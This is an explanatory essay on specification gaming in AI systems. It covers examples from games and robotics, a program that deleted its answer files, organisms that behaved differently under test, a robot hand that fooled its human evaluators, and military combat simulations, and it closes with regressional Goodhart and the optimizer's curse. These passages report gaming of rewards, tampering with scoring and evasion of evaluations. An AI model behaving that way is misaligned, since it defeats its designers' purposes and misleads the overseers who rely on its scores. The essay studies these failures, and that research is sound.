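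Whether "box surfing" is gaming is debatable, since the seekers did achieve the game's goal of finding the hiders. Baker and colleagues present surfing as one of six stages of increasingly skilful play, but elsewhere in the paper as an exploit of an inaccuracy they would like to remove. It counts as gaming if they wanted skills that would work in a real room. Krakovna's spreadsheet lists a clearer case from the same project. Before the designers added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally grabbed a box and ran away with it for ever.

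### Fooling the measurement

The original paper's account of the block-flipping robot arm differs a little from the version that later summaries made famous. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) found that the arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, so they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. One of these gave 0.25 for grasping the brick. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they described as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While designing the rewards, however, they measured the height of the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

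In another failed attempt, the arm picked the brick up and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Under the published reward values, though, stacking scores more than holding the brick. Holding it could score at most 0.5 per step, or 75 points over a run of 150 steps, while the arms that stacked reliably scored over 100. Only a new reward would help the boat, which scored more by circling than it could by finishing. The arm had got stuck before reaching a better policy, so changing how it trained could help too. Popov and colleagues got better results from all their shaped rewards when they began some runs with the brick already in the gripper. Their trained arm eventually stacked the brick in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

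Designers can avoid writing a reward formula by asking people to judge the behaviour, but people judge what they can see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, with a reward learned from human feedback. The hand hovered between the camera and the object, so that from the evaluator's viewpoint it seemed to be holding the object.

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted to evolve creatures that jumped, but the first two ways of measuring jumps were flawed. Krcah first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. Watching them revealed that each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked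 its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot up.

The same thing happens with software. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files. One version deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every version a perfect score because it had nothing to compare against. Returning an empty list is ordinary gaming, but deleting the files is reward tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because it interfered with the process that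 computed the score, and random changes to a program were enough to produce it.

Charles Ofria had a more persistent problem in an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster, so whenever one mutated, the system timed the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The tests always used the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped copying whenever they received those inputs. When Ofria switched to random inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied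 faster than its ancestors.

### Stopping the game

Some programs avoid a bad result by preventing the game from reaching one. PlayFun, which Tom Murphy wrote in 2013 to play old Nintendo games, was bad at Tetris. When the next piece was about to end the game, it paused and never resumed. If a program predicts that every other move will lose and its objective doesn't penalise waiting, pausing is the best move. *Specification Gaming Examples* adds that when PlayFun was about to lose at ice hockey, it triggered a bug that made one of the opposing players disappear and forced a draw. An agent playing Road Runner instead killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second.

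A program can also win by making its opponent crash. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to compete at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, could choose squares extremely far away, and it began to win many games by immediately playing such a move. The other programs expanded their stored copies of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

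### What the cases have in common

The table compares ten of these cases. In the middle column, a behaviour counts as easier if the search would need less precision or less training to find it.

| Case | What the reward left out | Easier than the task? | Where the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Finishing the race | Unclear, as it takes good timing | The boat's route |
| Circling bicycle | Ground lost by riding away | Probably | The bicycle's path |
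| Falling creatures | Moving under their own power | Yes | Their movement after the fall |
| Toppling jumpers | Getting off the ground | Yes | Their movement |
| Box surfers | Nothing | No | The simulator's physics |
| Flipped brick | Holding the brick | Yes | The gripper |
| Hovering hand | Touching the object | Yes | A view from the side |
| Sorting program | Keeping the numbers | Yes | The program's output |
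| Paused Tetris | Continuing to play | Yes | The frozen screen |
| Distant tic-tac-toe move | Nothing | Yes | The opponent's crash |

In eight of the ten cases, the reward covered only part of what the designers wanted. The box surfers and the tic-tac-toe player are exceptions, because finding the hiders and winning the match were the stated aims. In these two cases, the designers had left out an assumption about the environment, that boxes stay put under their riders or that opponents don't crash. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly enough to include such assumptions, so these two cases also fit the pattern. But this broad sense makes the pattern less informative. If the specification includes everything the designers took for granted, then any high-scoring behaviour they dislike proves that it was incomplete, and no case could count against the pattern.

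Every case surprised the people involved, partly because surprising cases are the ones that get collected. If a designer foresees a loophole and closes it, there is no exploit to report. Lehman and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake. An exploit seems obvious once someone has explained it, so readers may underestimate how hard it was to predict. A better reason to expect surprises is that a search can try so many behaviours. For example, no designer could have imagined every game in 380 million rounds of hide-and-seek.

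Lehman and colleagues also observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. Falling over needs less coordination than walking, and a program can return an empty list without sorting anything. An experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici helps explain why this matters, although nothing in it went wrong. They evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers almost straight at the light with delicate corrections, but many of the evolved robots reached it by spinning. A very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while only a tiny share produced the textbook behaviour. A search that starts at random is more likely to find a solution that works over a wide range of settings than one that needs precise adjustment, whether or not that solution was intended.

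When no ordinary strategy can earn as much as an exploit, further training favours the exploit even if it is hard to learn. The seekers took more than three times as many games to learn box surfing as they had needed to learn to use ramps, so simplicity doesn't explain why they surfed. They had no ordinary way into the shelter once the hiders had locked the ramps away. The boat's loop isn't obviously simpler than racing either, but it scored more than the boat could have earned by completing the course normally.

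The score alone did not reveal any of these failures. The boat's score and the tenfold improvement in jumping would both have looked like successes on a chart. Sometimes a score is so good that it makes people suspicious. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the video game Q*bert that raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The player had found a bug that stopped the game from moving to the next level and kept adding points. An evolved program for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck also aroused suspicion because it was almost perfect almost immediately. But AlphaGo's results were extraordinary too, and they were genuine, so distinguishing an exploit from real skill requires evidence other than the score.

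Researchers often discover gaming by watching the behaviour, as Lockheed Martin's team did with recordings of its simulated dogfights. Other cases require an expert. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, and it produced layouts that scored very well on a standard geological measure. A specialist saw at once that the layouts were chaotic piles of rock, which nobody experienced with such data would accept. An additional measurement can help if it is sensitive to the particular exploit. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes moved during hide-and-seek, but surfing increased that distance only slightly.

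One change was sometimes enough to close a loophole, as with the falling creatures. But Krcah's change replaced one exploit with another, and Ofria needed several attempts. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms in the same place, which the physicists' energy model allowed. They corrected the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. In all these cases, people made the repairs after seeing the failure in a simulation, where a failure does little harm.

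### A list without a denominator

Krakovna told AI Impacts that the evidence for specification gaming is strong, and the catalogue makes it hard to dispute that gaming happens. Its cases come from evolution, reinforcement learning and planning programs, and from tasks as different as jumping and repairing code, so they cannot all be due to a quirk in one algorithm. The catalogue cannot show how often gaming happens, because nobody knows how many projects could have produced an entry. Seventy cases would be 7 per cent of 1,000 projects but less than a tenth of 1 per cent of 100,000. The list's growth since 2018 also does not show that gaming has become more common, because researchers have run more experiments since then and more of them have heard of the list.

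The number of cases is also uncertain. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection, which favours striking stories, but they also say that researchers usually treat such results as a nuisance, fix them and never publish them. Judging from experience rather than a count, they think that a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select for and what they selected for is probably the most common surprise in their field. To measure a rate, researchers would have to choose the tasks and define gaming in advance, train agents on every task, and examine all the results, including the ones that looked fine. Some later studies of language models do something close to this.

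The catalogue probably also gives a misleading picture of what gaming looks like. A boat going in circles is obvious in a few seconds of video and fun to share. The invented escort drone that chases enemy aircraft would be much harder to spot, because most of its convoys still get home. Unless the navy knew that another policy did better, it might assume the lost ships were normal for a dangerous route.

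## Cases from combat simulations and war games

Reports of specification gaming in military simulations are few, and their evidence varies in strength. In a clear case, a program scored well through behaviour that defeated its designers' or organisers' purpose, and both the behaviour and the purpose are documented. A case is arguable if people could reasonably disagree about the goal, or if the program may simply have failed to learn. The weakest cases show only reward sensitivity. The program's behaviour changed with the reward, as expected, but nobody reported a high score that defeated the purpose.

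### Eurisko's fleets

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist then at Stanford, wrote Eurisko to discover useful rules of thumb, or heuristics, by experiment. In 1981 he entered it in a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller. Each entrant designed a war fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, and the fleets fought each other. Eurisko designed fleets, ran simulated battles between them, and used the results to revise the designs and its heuristics for making them. Eurisko used heuristic search rather than reinforcement learning, but victories in simulated battles guided it as a reward would.

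George Johnson's 1984 profile, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, describes Eurisko's winning fleet of 96 small ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. For 1982 the organisers changed the rules so that a fleet's agility counted. *How David Beats Goliath*, a 2009 *New Yorker* article for which Malcolm Gladwell interviewed Lenat, reports that Eurisko then sank its own ships as soon as they were damaged. Damage slows a ship, and removing the slowest ship raises a fleet's agility whether the rules count the average or the minimum. Eurisko won again. The organisers told Lenat they would end the tournament if it won another time, and he stopped entering.

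Accounts of the first fleet disagree about whether its ships were armoured. The earliest describes them as heavily armoured. In Gladwell's article, however, Lenat recalls a huge number of ships with powerful weapons but no defences and no ability to move, and Krakovna's spreadsheet also describes them as stationary and defenceless. The earlier description is probably more accurate, since it is more specific and was written within a few years of the tournament.

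Lenat, who understood the rules, also chose which of Eurisko's discoveries to keep. In his 1983 article on the program, he wrote that he reviewed its results about every twelve hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he liked. He credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone.

Sinking damaged ships is a clear case of gaming, because a rule meant to favour mobile fleets ended up rewarding a commander for destroying his own ships. The 1981 fleet is only arguably one, because using many small armoured ships is not obviously improper, and the rule change shows only that the organisers disliked the result. Almost all the evidence for both cases comes from Lenat.

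### The perfect brake

Lehman and colleagues report that in the 1990s Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to write programs controlling the brakes on a cable that catches aircraft landing on a carrier. The programs had to stop the aircraft with as little force as possible. Feldt expected this to be difficult, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once.

The evolved programs were exploiting a numerical overflow. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and a number too large for that space can wrap round to a small one. For example, a counter with 16 binary digits runs from 0 to 65,535, so 65,536 registers as 0. The programs braked hard enough to wreck a real aircraft landing on a carrier, but the force was so large that the simulator's figure for it overflowed to zero, which earned a perfect score.

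This is the clearest of the military cases because the designer's purpose is not in dispute, the score was the highest possible, and Feldt found the exact cause. The designer was right to reward low force, but the simulator calculated the force incorrectly.

### Scoring a dogfight

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials offer the most detailed public record of a combat reward in reinforcement learning. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest. Under its scoring rule, which Pope and colleagues give in full, an aircraft with its opponent inside the firing cone did damage at a rate of

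(3000 − d) ÷ 2500 per second,

where d is the distance in feet, from 500 to 3,000. Because the cone was only two degrees wide, the attacker had to keep its nose within about one degree of the target.

| Distance | Damage per second | Width of the cone |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 1.0 | 17 feet |
| 1,750 feet | 0.5 | 61 feet |
| 2,750 feet | 0.1 | 96 feet |

One second of accurate aim at 500 feet did as much damage as ten seconds at 2,750 feet, but the closer shot had to pass through a much narrower cone.

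An aircraft also won if its opponent dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw. The altitude rule made it possible to win without firing, much as the tic-tac-toe program won by crashing its opponents. Lockheed Martin's agent does not appear to have relied on this. In the company's results, the version entered in the final won 191 of 300 evaluation fights, and only eight of those wins came from the opponent flying too low.

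The more interesting behaviour was the head-on attack. Fighter pilots traditionally try to get behind an opponent, where they can shoot without being shot at. One of Lockheed's three flying policies had a reward that reflected this. Its reward for position was close to +1 when the agent pointed straight at its opponent from directly behind, and close to −1 when the two aircraft were nose to nose. The simpler term that the team gave the other two policies, the "shooters", was

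−(θ ÷ 180)^(4/9),

where θ is the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent. This is zero, its highest possible value, whenever the agent is pointing at the opponent, regardless of which way the opponent is facing. A head-on approach went from one of the worst positions to one of the best. The shooters also lost points whenever the opponent could aim at them, so a head-on pass still carried a risk, but they learned to attack from every side.

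The official damage formula makes clear why this paid. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, each at 400 knots, so that the gap closes at about 1,350 feet per second. They cross the firing zone from 3,000 to 500 feet in just under two seconds. If one of them keeps its nose on target throughout, the total damage is

1250 ÷ 1350 ≈ 0.93,

where 1,250 comes from adding up the damage formula over the whole zone. An aircraft sitting 1,750 feet behind its opponent would do the same damage in the same time, but first it would have to win a turning fight to get there. The head-on attacker can shoot at the first pass. Its opponent has the same chance, so the advantage goes to whichever aircraft aims more accurately.

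DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who worked on the contest at Johns Hopkins, report in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, owed its success to "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks". It beat Lockheed's agent 16 to 4 in the final, then beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger 5 to 0, mostly with quick kills as the two aircraft first met. Banger used tactics close to those F-16 pilots learn. He survived the first passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring sharply up and down as well as sideways.

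### Was it gaming?

The contest simplified real combat in at least two ways that favoured these attacks. First, the simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, with no noise. DeMay and colleagues count this perfect information among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics". Banger's virtual-reality headset displayed information intended to match what the agent received, but he had to read it and react, whereas the agent could correct its aim fifty times a second. With a target zone one degree either side of the nose, even a small error in the opponent's estimated position would matter.

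The scoring also simplified safety. Two aircraft 500 feet apart and closing at 1,350 feet per second are less than four tenths of a second from a collision. The scoring rules that Pope and colleagues describe award no damage inside 500 feet, but they do not deduct anything for a near miss. The penalty Lockheed gave its agent for getting too close applied only when the agent was behind the opponent, and the two shooter policies did not have it. Practice fights between human pilots have safety rules, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. DeMay and colleagues do not say that the score left out such rules, so their account does not support the stronger claim that the agents won by breaking rules the pilot had to follow.

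Whether "gaming" is a fair word is arguable and depends on the goal. If the goal was to win simulated dogfights under the published rules, the agents did what DARPA wanted. DeMay and colleagues present the trials as a test of whether an algorithm could learn close-range air combat, and they conclude that it could. Lockheed's team also chose to remove the angle term and explained the head-on attacks as a result of that choice, which is very different from discovering an unintended exploit. The label fits much better if the goal was to find tactics that a real F-16 could use, because a high score that depends on perfect information and unpenalized near misses is a poor guide to those tactics.

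DeMay and colleagues on the Johns Hopkins team did warn that reward shaping in general is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". They preferred to train their own agents with a curriculum, which starts with easy fights and gradually moves to the real one. Lockheed's results suggest why teams use shaping anyway. Its agent had three flying policies and another policy that chose between them. In one version, the company rewarded the choosing policy only for getting into firing positions and keeping the opponent out of them, which is close to the official score. Over 300 fights, this version won 91 more than it lost. Two later versions kept the same flying policies but added penalties for pointing away from the opponent and flying too low. They won 119 and 126 more than they lost. The comparison is imperfect because the starting positions in training also changed.

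### Agents that avoid the fight

An agent that loses points for being shot down may learn that avoiding combat is safest. This is the most common concern in the remaining cases and the hardest to classify, because an agent that has not learned to fight behaves in much the same way.

*Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that RAND trained to plan attacks on air defences. In very simplified missions, jammers or decoys helped strike aircraft against surface-to-air missiles. Some agents learned to cooperate, with the strike aircraft making use of the jamming. The team also found that reward functions "can drastically change AI behavior in often unexpected ways", and advised designers to ensure that rewards capture "risk and intent".

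An invented example shows how drastic such a change can be. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of earning 10 points and a 30% chance of losing the aircraft, which carries a penalty of L points. Attacking is then worth 7 − 0.3L on average, and staying away is worth nothing. At L = 20 the attack is worth 1 point, so the trained agent always attacks. At L = 25 it is worth −0.5, so the agent never does. Raising the penalty by a quarter has reversed the policy. This reversal alone is not gaming, because the agent is right to stay away if the aircraft is really worth 25 points compared with the target. RAND's finding therefore counts as reward sensitivity, and the advice about intent is sound because only a statement of what an aircraft is worth could show whether the agent is gaming the reward or choosing correctly.

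Zhang and colleagues point to another difficulty specific to this kind of mission. Real missions against air defences provide very little data by machine learning standards, and nearly all of them succeeded. There is therefore little evidence to check a simulated agent against, and almost none from failed missions.

In *MiniHedgemony*, a course report labelled 2025, Stanford students Wang and Soatto describe a simplified version of Hedgemony, a RAND war game about dividing limited defence resources. Two agents with different roles move simultaneously for 20 turns. When the reward followed the game's own rules, later generations of agents steadily beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. The students then tried adding an extra penalty for bad outcomes, to make agents averse to losses, or a cost for taking action. They wanted to see whether this would produce different strategies, perhaps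 more cautious or disciplined ones. Instead, many games ran out of time with little happening, and in some runs the two sides learned behaviour that "jointly preserved score".

The arithmetic of loss aversion explains how two opponents can end up in this position without any agreement. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a battle. If a win is worth 1 and a loss costs 1, fighting is worth nothing on average, the same as waiting. If a loss costs 2 instead, fighting is worth

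½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5

to each of them. The extra penalty has turned a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss into one that both sides do better to avoid. Adding a cost for every action makes fighting worse still. Wang and Soatto knew that their penalties did not have the safe form that Ng and colleagues had identified, and expected them to change how the agents played. They also suggest that the game already rewarded hedging, so the penalty counted the same incentive twice.

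This comes close to clear gaming, since the passive agents did well on the terms that the students had added. It remains arguable because training never stabilized. Wang and Soatto report that the added terms also discouraged exploration, so some of the passivity may have been poor learning. One test would be to take an active agent trained on the ordinary reward and score it under the loss-averse one. If it scored lower than the passive agents, they had learned the behavior that the loss-averse reward favored.

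The second case comes from OneSAF, a simulation that the US Army uses for training and analysis. An undated slide deck by Kelly, Pevey and Roach, *Reinforcement learning for autonomous and novel behavior in OneSAF*, describes a ground unit tasked with killing an enemy patrol and occupying a town. The reward combined speed, distance to the destination, the unit's own health, the enemy's health, and a penalty for leaving the area. In one recorded run, the unit moved through the town and avoided damage but did not fire "even when conditions are right". In another, it stayed off the road and hid from the enemy.

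Kelly and colleagues attribute this to the limited feedback the unit got from shooting. A command to fire took effect only after a delay, and the unit seldom met the enemy, so it had little chance to connect shooting with its results, whereas movement brought feedback at every step. The behavior can look like gaming because only one of the five parts of the reward required shooting. The unit could move quickly, reach the town, stay healthy and remain in bounds without firing at anyone. Kelly and colleagues gave the unit four stars for movement and one for firing, and say that the army's existing hand-written rules still produced better shooting.

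Kelly and colleagues list the hiding among the agent's "novel" solutions and partly attribute it to the agent's weak shooting. Other runs support this explanation. The unit sometimes waited behind buildings for the patrol to stop and then fired, or spotted the enemy and moved far away before shooting, possibly because the enemy was less accurate at long range. A unit that had learned to avoid combat to preserve its health would have had no reason to do this. Without the scores for hiding and fighting, calling the hiding specification gaming is arguable at best, and the agent more likely failed to learn.

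### Rewarding the shot instead of the hit

*Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2015), from the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, shows that a more informative reward can also make an agent worse, with no gaming involved. The team trained two simulated fighters to shoot down a third with missiles. The learning method chose sets of if-then rules from a list and made the rules in successful sets more likely to be chosen again. The team compared three rewards. The first gave 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The second used expert knowledge, with three quarters of the reward for winning, an eighth for good use of time and an eighth for good use of missiles. The third ignored whether a missile hit and rewarded its probability of hitting, which in this simulation fell steadily with distance, from 1 at launch to 0 after 80 kilometres.

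The third reward was meant to remove the effect of luck. A pilot can fire from an excellent position and miss, or fire from a hopeless one and hit, so a reward for hits gives the wrong feedback in both cases. Missiles did no damage during training, so a run could continue after the first one arrived. Each missile earned its chance of hitting multiplied by the reward still left. If the first had a 10 per cent chance of hitting and the second an 80 per cent chance, they earned 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

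The reward based on hit probabilities produced the best fighters, by 10 to 19 per cent over the other two. Surprisingly, the reward based on expert knowledge did worse on average than rewarding wins alone. In a later version of the experiment, for the thesis *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) found final win rates of 62.5 per cent with expert knowledge, 63.5 per cent with wins alone and 71.5 per cent with hit probabilities. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, so expert knowledge did not improve the fighters' final performance and may have made no difference to it.

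Toubman blames the two added factors, time and missiles. The thesis's formula for updating the rules suggests a more specific reason. After each fight with total reward r, the weight of the rules involved changed by

100 × (r − 0.5), but never by less than −25.

Under the expert reward, a losing team could earn at most a quarter of a point, for surviving a long time and firing all its missiles. The formula converts that score to −25, and the limit raises any lower result to −25. Every defeat therefore had the same effect, regardless of its grade. Victories were still graded, but the grading only weakened their effect. A win changed the weights by between 25 and 50, whereas under the plain reward it always changed them by 50.

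The expert reward does protect against one kind of gaming. The best possible defeat earns 0.25 and the worst possible victory 0.75, so an agent can't score higher by losing than by winning. Some other designs have no such gap. Toubman describes a 2018 air-combat simulation by Leuenberger and Wiering that gave up to 0.1 points per step for altitude, to keep the agent in the air, and 5 points for each bullet that hit. Five hits destroyed the opponent. Ignoring discounting, 250 steps at maximum altitude earn as much as shooting the opponent down, and the altitude reward continues as long as the fight does. The same reward structure kept the CoastRunners boat in its lagoon. Toubman does not report that the agent exploited it, so it is a weakness in the design and not a case of gaming. The Dutch experiments themselves show only sensitivity to the choice of reward.

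### Penalties chosen in advance

Researchers have recently tried to rule out such behaviour before training starts. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), a Swiss team that includes researchers from the country's defence procurement agency, trained groups of simulated fighter aircraft. An agent earned 1 to 2 points for a kill and lost 2 for being shot down, 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for flying off the map. The team chose the last penalty so that an agent that made two kills, worth at most 4 points, and then left the map would finish with a negative total.

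This precaution is weaker than it looks, because an agent loses 5 points for leaving the map however many kills it has made, so it would do better to stay even if its total were positive. The sign of the total does matter when the agent is compared with one that never fights and scores zero. An agent that shoots well but is still clumsy near the edges now does better by avoiding combat. Similarly, an aircraft that kills one opponent and then dies never scores above zero, although a real commander might welcome a one-for-one trade. Penalties large enough to discourage reckless play can therefore produce the same passive play as in *MiniHedgemony*. Selmonaj and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with stationary opponents, so that agents learn to shoot before combat becomes dangerous.

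Their reward for a kill has a problem that a reader can check by hand. Part of it should encourage agents to save ammunition. As printed, it is

(full load − ammunition left) ÷ full load,

which is the share of the ammunition that the agent has already used. With a full load of 100 rounds, a kill with 90 rounds left earns 0.1 from this term, and a kill with 10 left earns 0.9. An agent trained on this formula would have a reason to waste shots before making a kill. The formula may be a misprint, and the program may calculate something else. But a reversed term like this one is easy to miss, since the agent would still learn to shoot down its opponents and its score would still rise.

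For the policy that controls an aircraft when it has to escape, the team used only penalties, so the total reward cannot exceed zero. The policy cannot collect points by prolonging a chase, the way the boat collected them by circling. Selmonaj and colleagues report that this worked better than rewarding the agent for escaping.

### How strong the record is

| Case | How the program learned | Grade | Main doubt |
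|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's sunken ships, 1982 | Heuristic search with human selection | Clear | The evidence is mostly Lenat's own account |
| Eurisko's small ships, 1981 | Heuristic search with human selection | Arguable | The fleet may not have defeated any purpose |
| Carrier brake | Simulated evolution | Clear | None about the gaming itself |
| Head-on dogfighting | Reinforcement learning | Arguable | Winning the contest may have been the whole goal |
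| *MiniHedgemony* time-outs | Reinforcement learning | Arguable | Training was unstable |
| Hiding in OneSAF | Reinforcement learning | Arguable | The unit had probably not learned to shoot |
| RAND's air-defence missions | Reinforcement learning | Reward sensitivity | No specific exploit |
| Dutch missile combat | Reinforcement learning | Reward sensitivity | No high score that defeated the purpose |

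Neither of the programs behind the clear cases used reinforcement learning. That is weak evidence that combat agents trained with reinforcement learning are safe, since the boat, the robot arm and the hide-and-seek players all learned that way. The absence of such agents from the clear cases may have more to do with what military researchers publish. Lockheed's paper, for example, describes the final rewards but not the flying that made the earlier ones unsatisfactory. Armed forces also keep much of their simulation work secret.

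### The tank detector

The best-known military story about a machine learning the wrong thing predates all of these programs and is probably false. In the story, an army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It works perfectly, even on photographs the researchers had held back for testing, but fails in the field. Somebody then notices that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones.

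Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the tank story in the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions differ on the weather, the number of photographs and the country, and none traces back to a first-hand report. In 1964, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall described a real project from the early 1960s to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, but their account mentions no such failure. The story may have grown out of a question about that kind of work.

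Even if the tank detector story were true, it would be closer to goal misgeneralisation than to an agent gaming a reward. The detector sorts pictures and takes no actions, and the fault lies in photographs that two different rules fit equally well. A careless choice of photographs could certainly cause such a failure. But like the story of the drone that attacked its operator, this one has no named project, date or data behind it, so it cannot count as evidence of how often such failures happen.

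## Selecting for high scores: regressional and extremal Goodhart

In the clearest cases so far, a search tried many behaviours and kept the ones that scored highest. Keeping the top scorers can cause trouble even if nobody has interfered with the score. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this with a simple model. A system has a set of possible states s. The goal G(s) is how good a state really is, and the metric M(s) is the score that somebody can measure. Since nobody can act on G directly, the person in charge chooses a threshold c and allows only the states with

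M(s) ≥ c.

Raising c makes the selection stricter. For a combat agent, the states could be 100 trained policies, with M as a policy's score in test fights and G as its value in real ones. Choosing a policy by its test score does not change how well it flies, so if it disappoints in real fights, the cause is the navy's choice of policy.

Selection alone can produce two of the four Goodhart effects. In regressional Goodhart, a high score is partly due to luck. In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores come from conditions in which the score no longer tracks the goal. Causal and adversarial Goodhart also require someone to act on the system.

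### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose that a policy's score is its true worth plus some noise, such as luck in the test fights:

M = G + X.

Suppose also that G and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. How good is a policy that scored m likely to be? G and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so neither should account for more of the score than the other. Their expected values add up to m, so each is m/2. A policy that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average. If the two variances differ, the same reasoning leads to

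expected G = m × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(X)).

Now suppose the navy tests 100 policies and keeps the one with the highest score. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 as the expected distance between the largest and smallest of 100 standard normal values. The distribution is symmetrical, so the largest is on average half that distance, about 2.51, above the mean. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The top score is therefore about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 on average, and the policy that earned it is worth half as much, about 1.77.

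The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates, using the values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

| Policies tested | Expected top score | Expected goal of the top scorer | Expected goal of the truly best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 2.75 |

The chosen policy here is far better than average, and testing more policies leads to an even better choice. The navy makes a mistake only if it believes the score and plans for a policy worth 3.55.

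*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect the name decision analysts use. If three options are equally good and the estimates of their value are unbiased, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that does not assume a normal distribution. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its estimate overshoots by at least as much. The best option's estimate overshoots by zero on average, because that option was not chosen for its estimate. The chosen option's estimate is therefore either correct or too high on average.

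The curse weakens when the options are easy to tell apart. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected overshoot is 0.54 and the best option wins 73 per cent of the time. When they are three apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. (The 2006 paper printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction put right.)

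Two late versions of Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent illustrate the size of the effect. Over 300 fights each, they won 119 and 126 more than they lost. Luck alone could easily move such a total by 15 in either direction. If the two versions were equally good, the higher total would overstate that version's true margin by about 0.56 × 15, or eight, on average, which is more than the difference of seven between them.

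### Correcting for luck

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate sceptically by combining it with what one expected before the test. In the example above, this means halving every score. Halving corrects the inflated forecasts but doesn't change the policies' ranking, so the navy still picks the same one.

The correction can change which policy is best to choose when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose policy A scored 3 in a short test with a noise variance of 1, and policy B scored 2.5 in a test with four times as many fights, which cuts the noise variance to 0.25. A's expected worth is 3 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1.5 and B's is 2.5 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 2, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

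Ben-Haim points out that it is hard to know where the probabilities in this method come from. An armed force that has never fought a particular kind of war has little basis for saying how much policies differ in real worth. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's original post on the four effects, suggests an alternative that needs less knowledge, which is to choose the winner with one measure and estimate how good it is with a second whose errors are independent. For a combat agent, this could mean running the winner through a fresh set of fights. The second test removes the luck of the first, but if both use the same simulator, its errors affect both results.

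### The objection that this is too mild

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but the best player is unlikely to be the tallest person. According to the reply, this is true, but a seven-foot player is still better on average than a shorter one. Height is as good a guide among very tall people as it was before, so its relationship to ability hasn't collapsed. The reply suggests reserving the term "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the error that any imperfect measure produces.

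The objection is right about averages. In the example with normal distributions, each extra point of score adds an average of half a point toward the goal, however high the score already is. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, similarly says that the curse is an error in the forecast and that the decisions are not bad.

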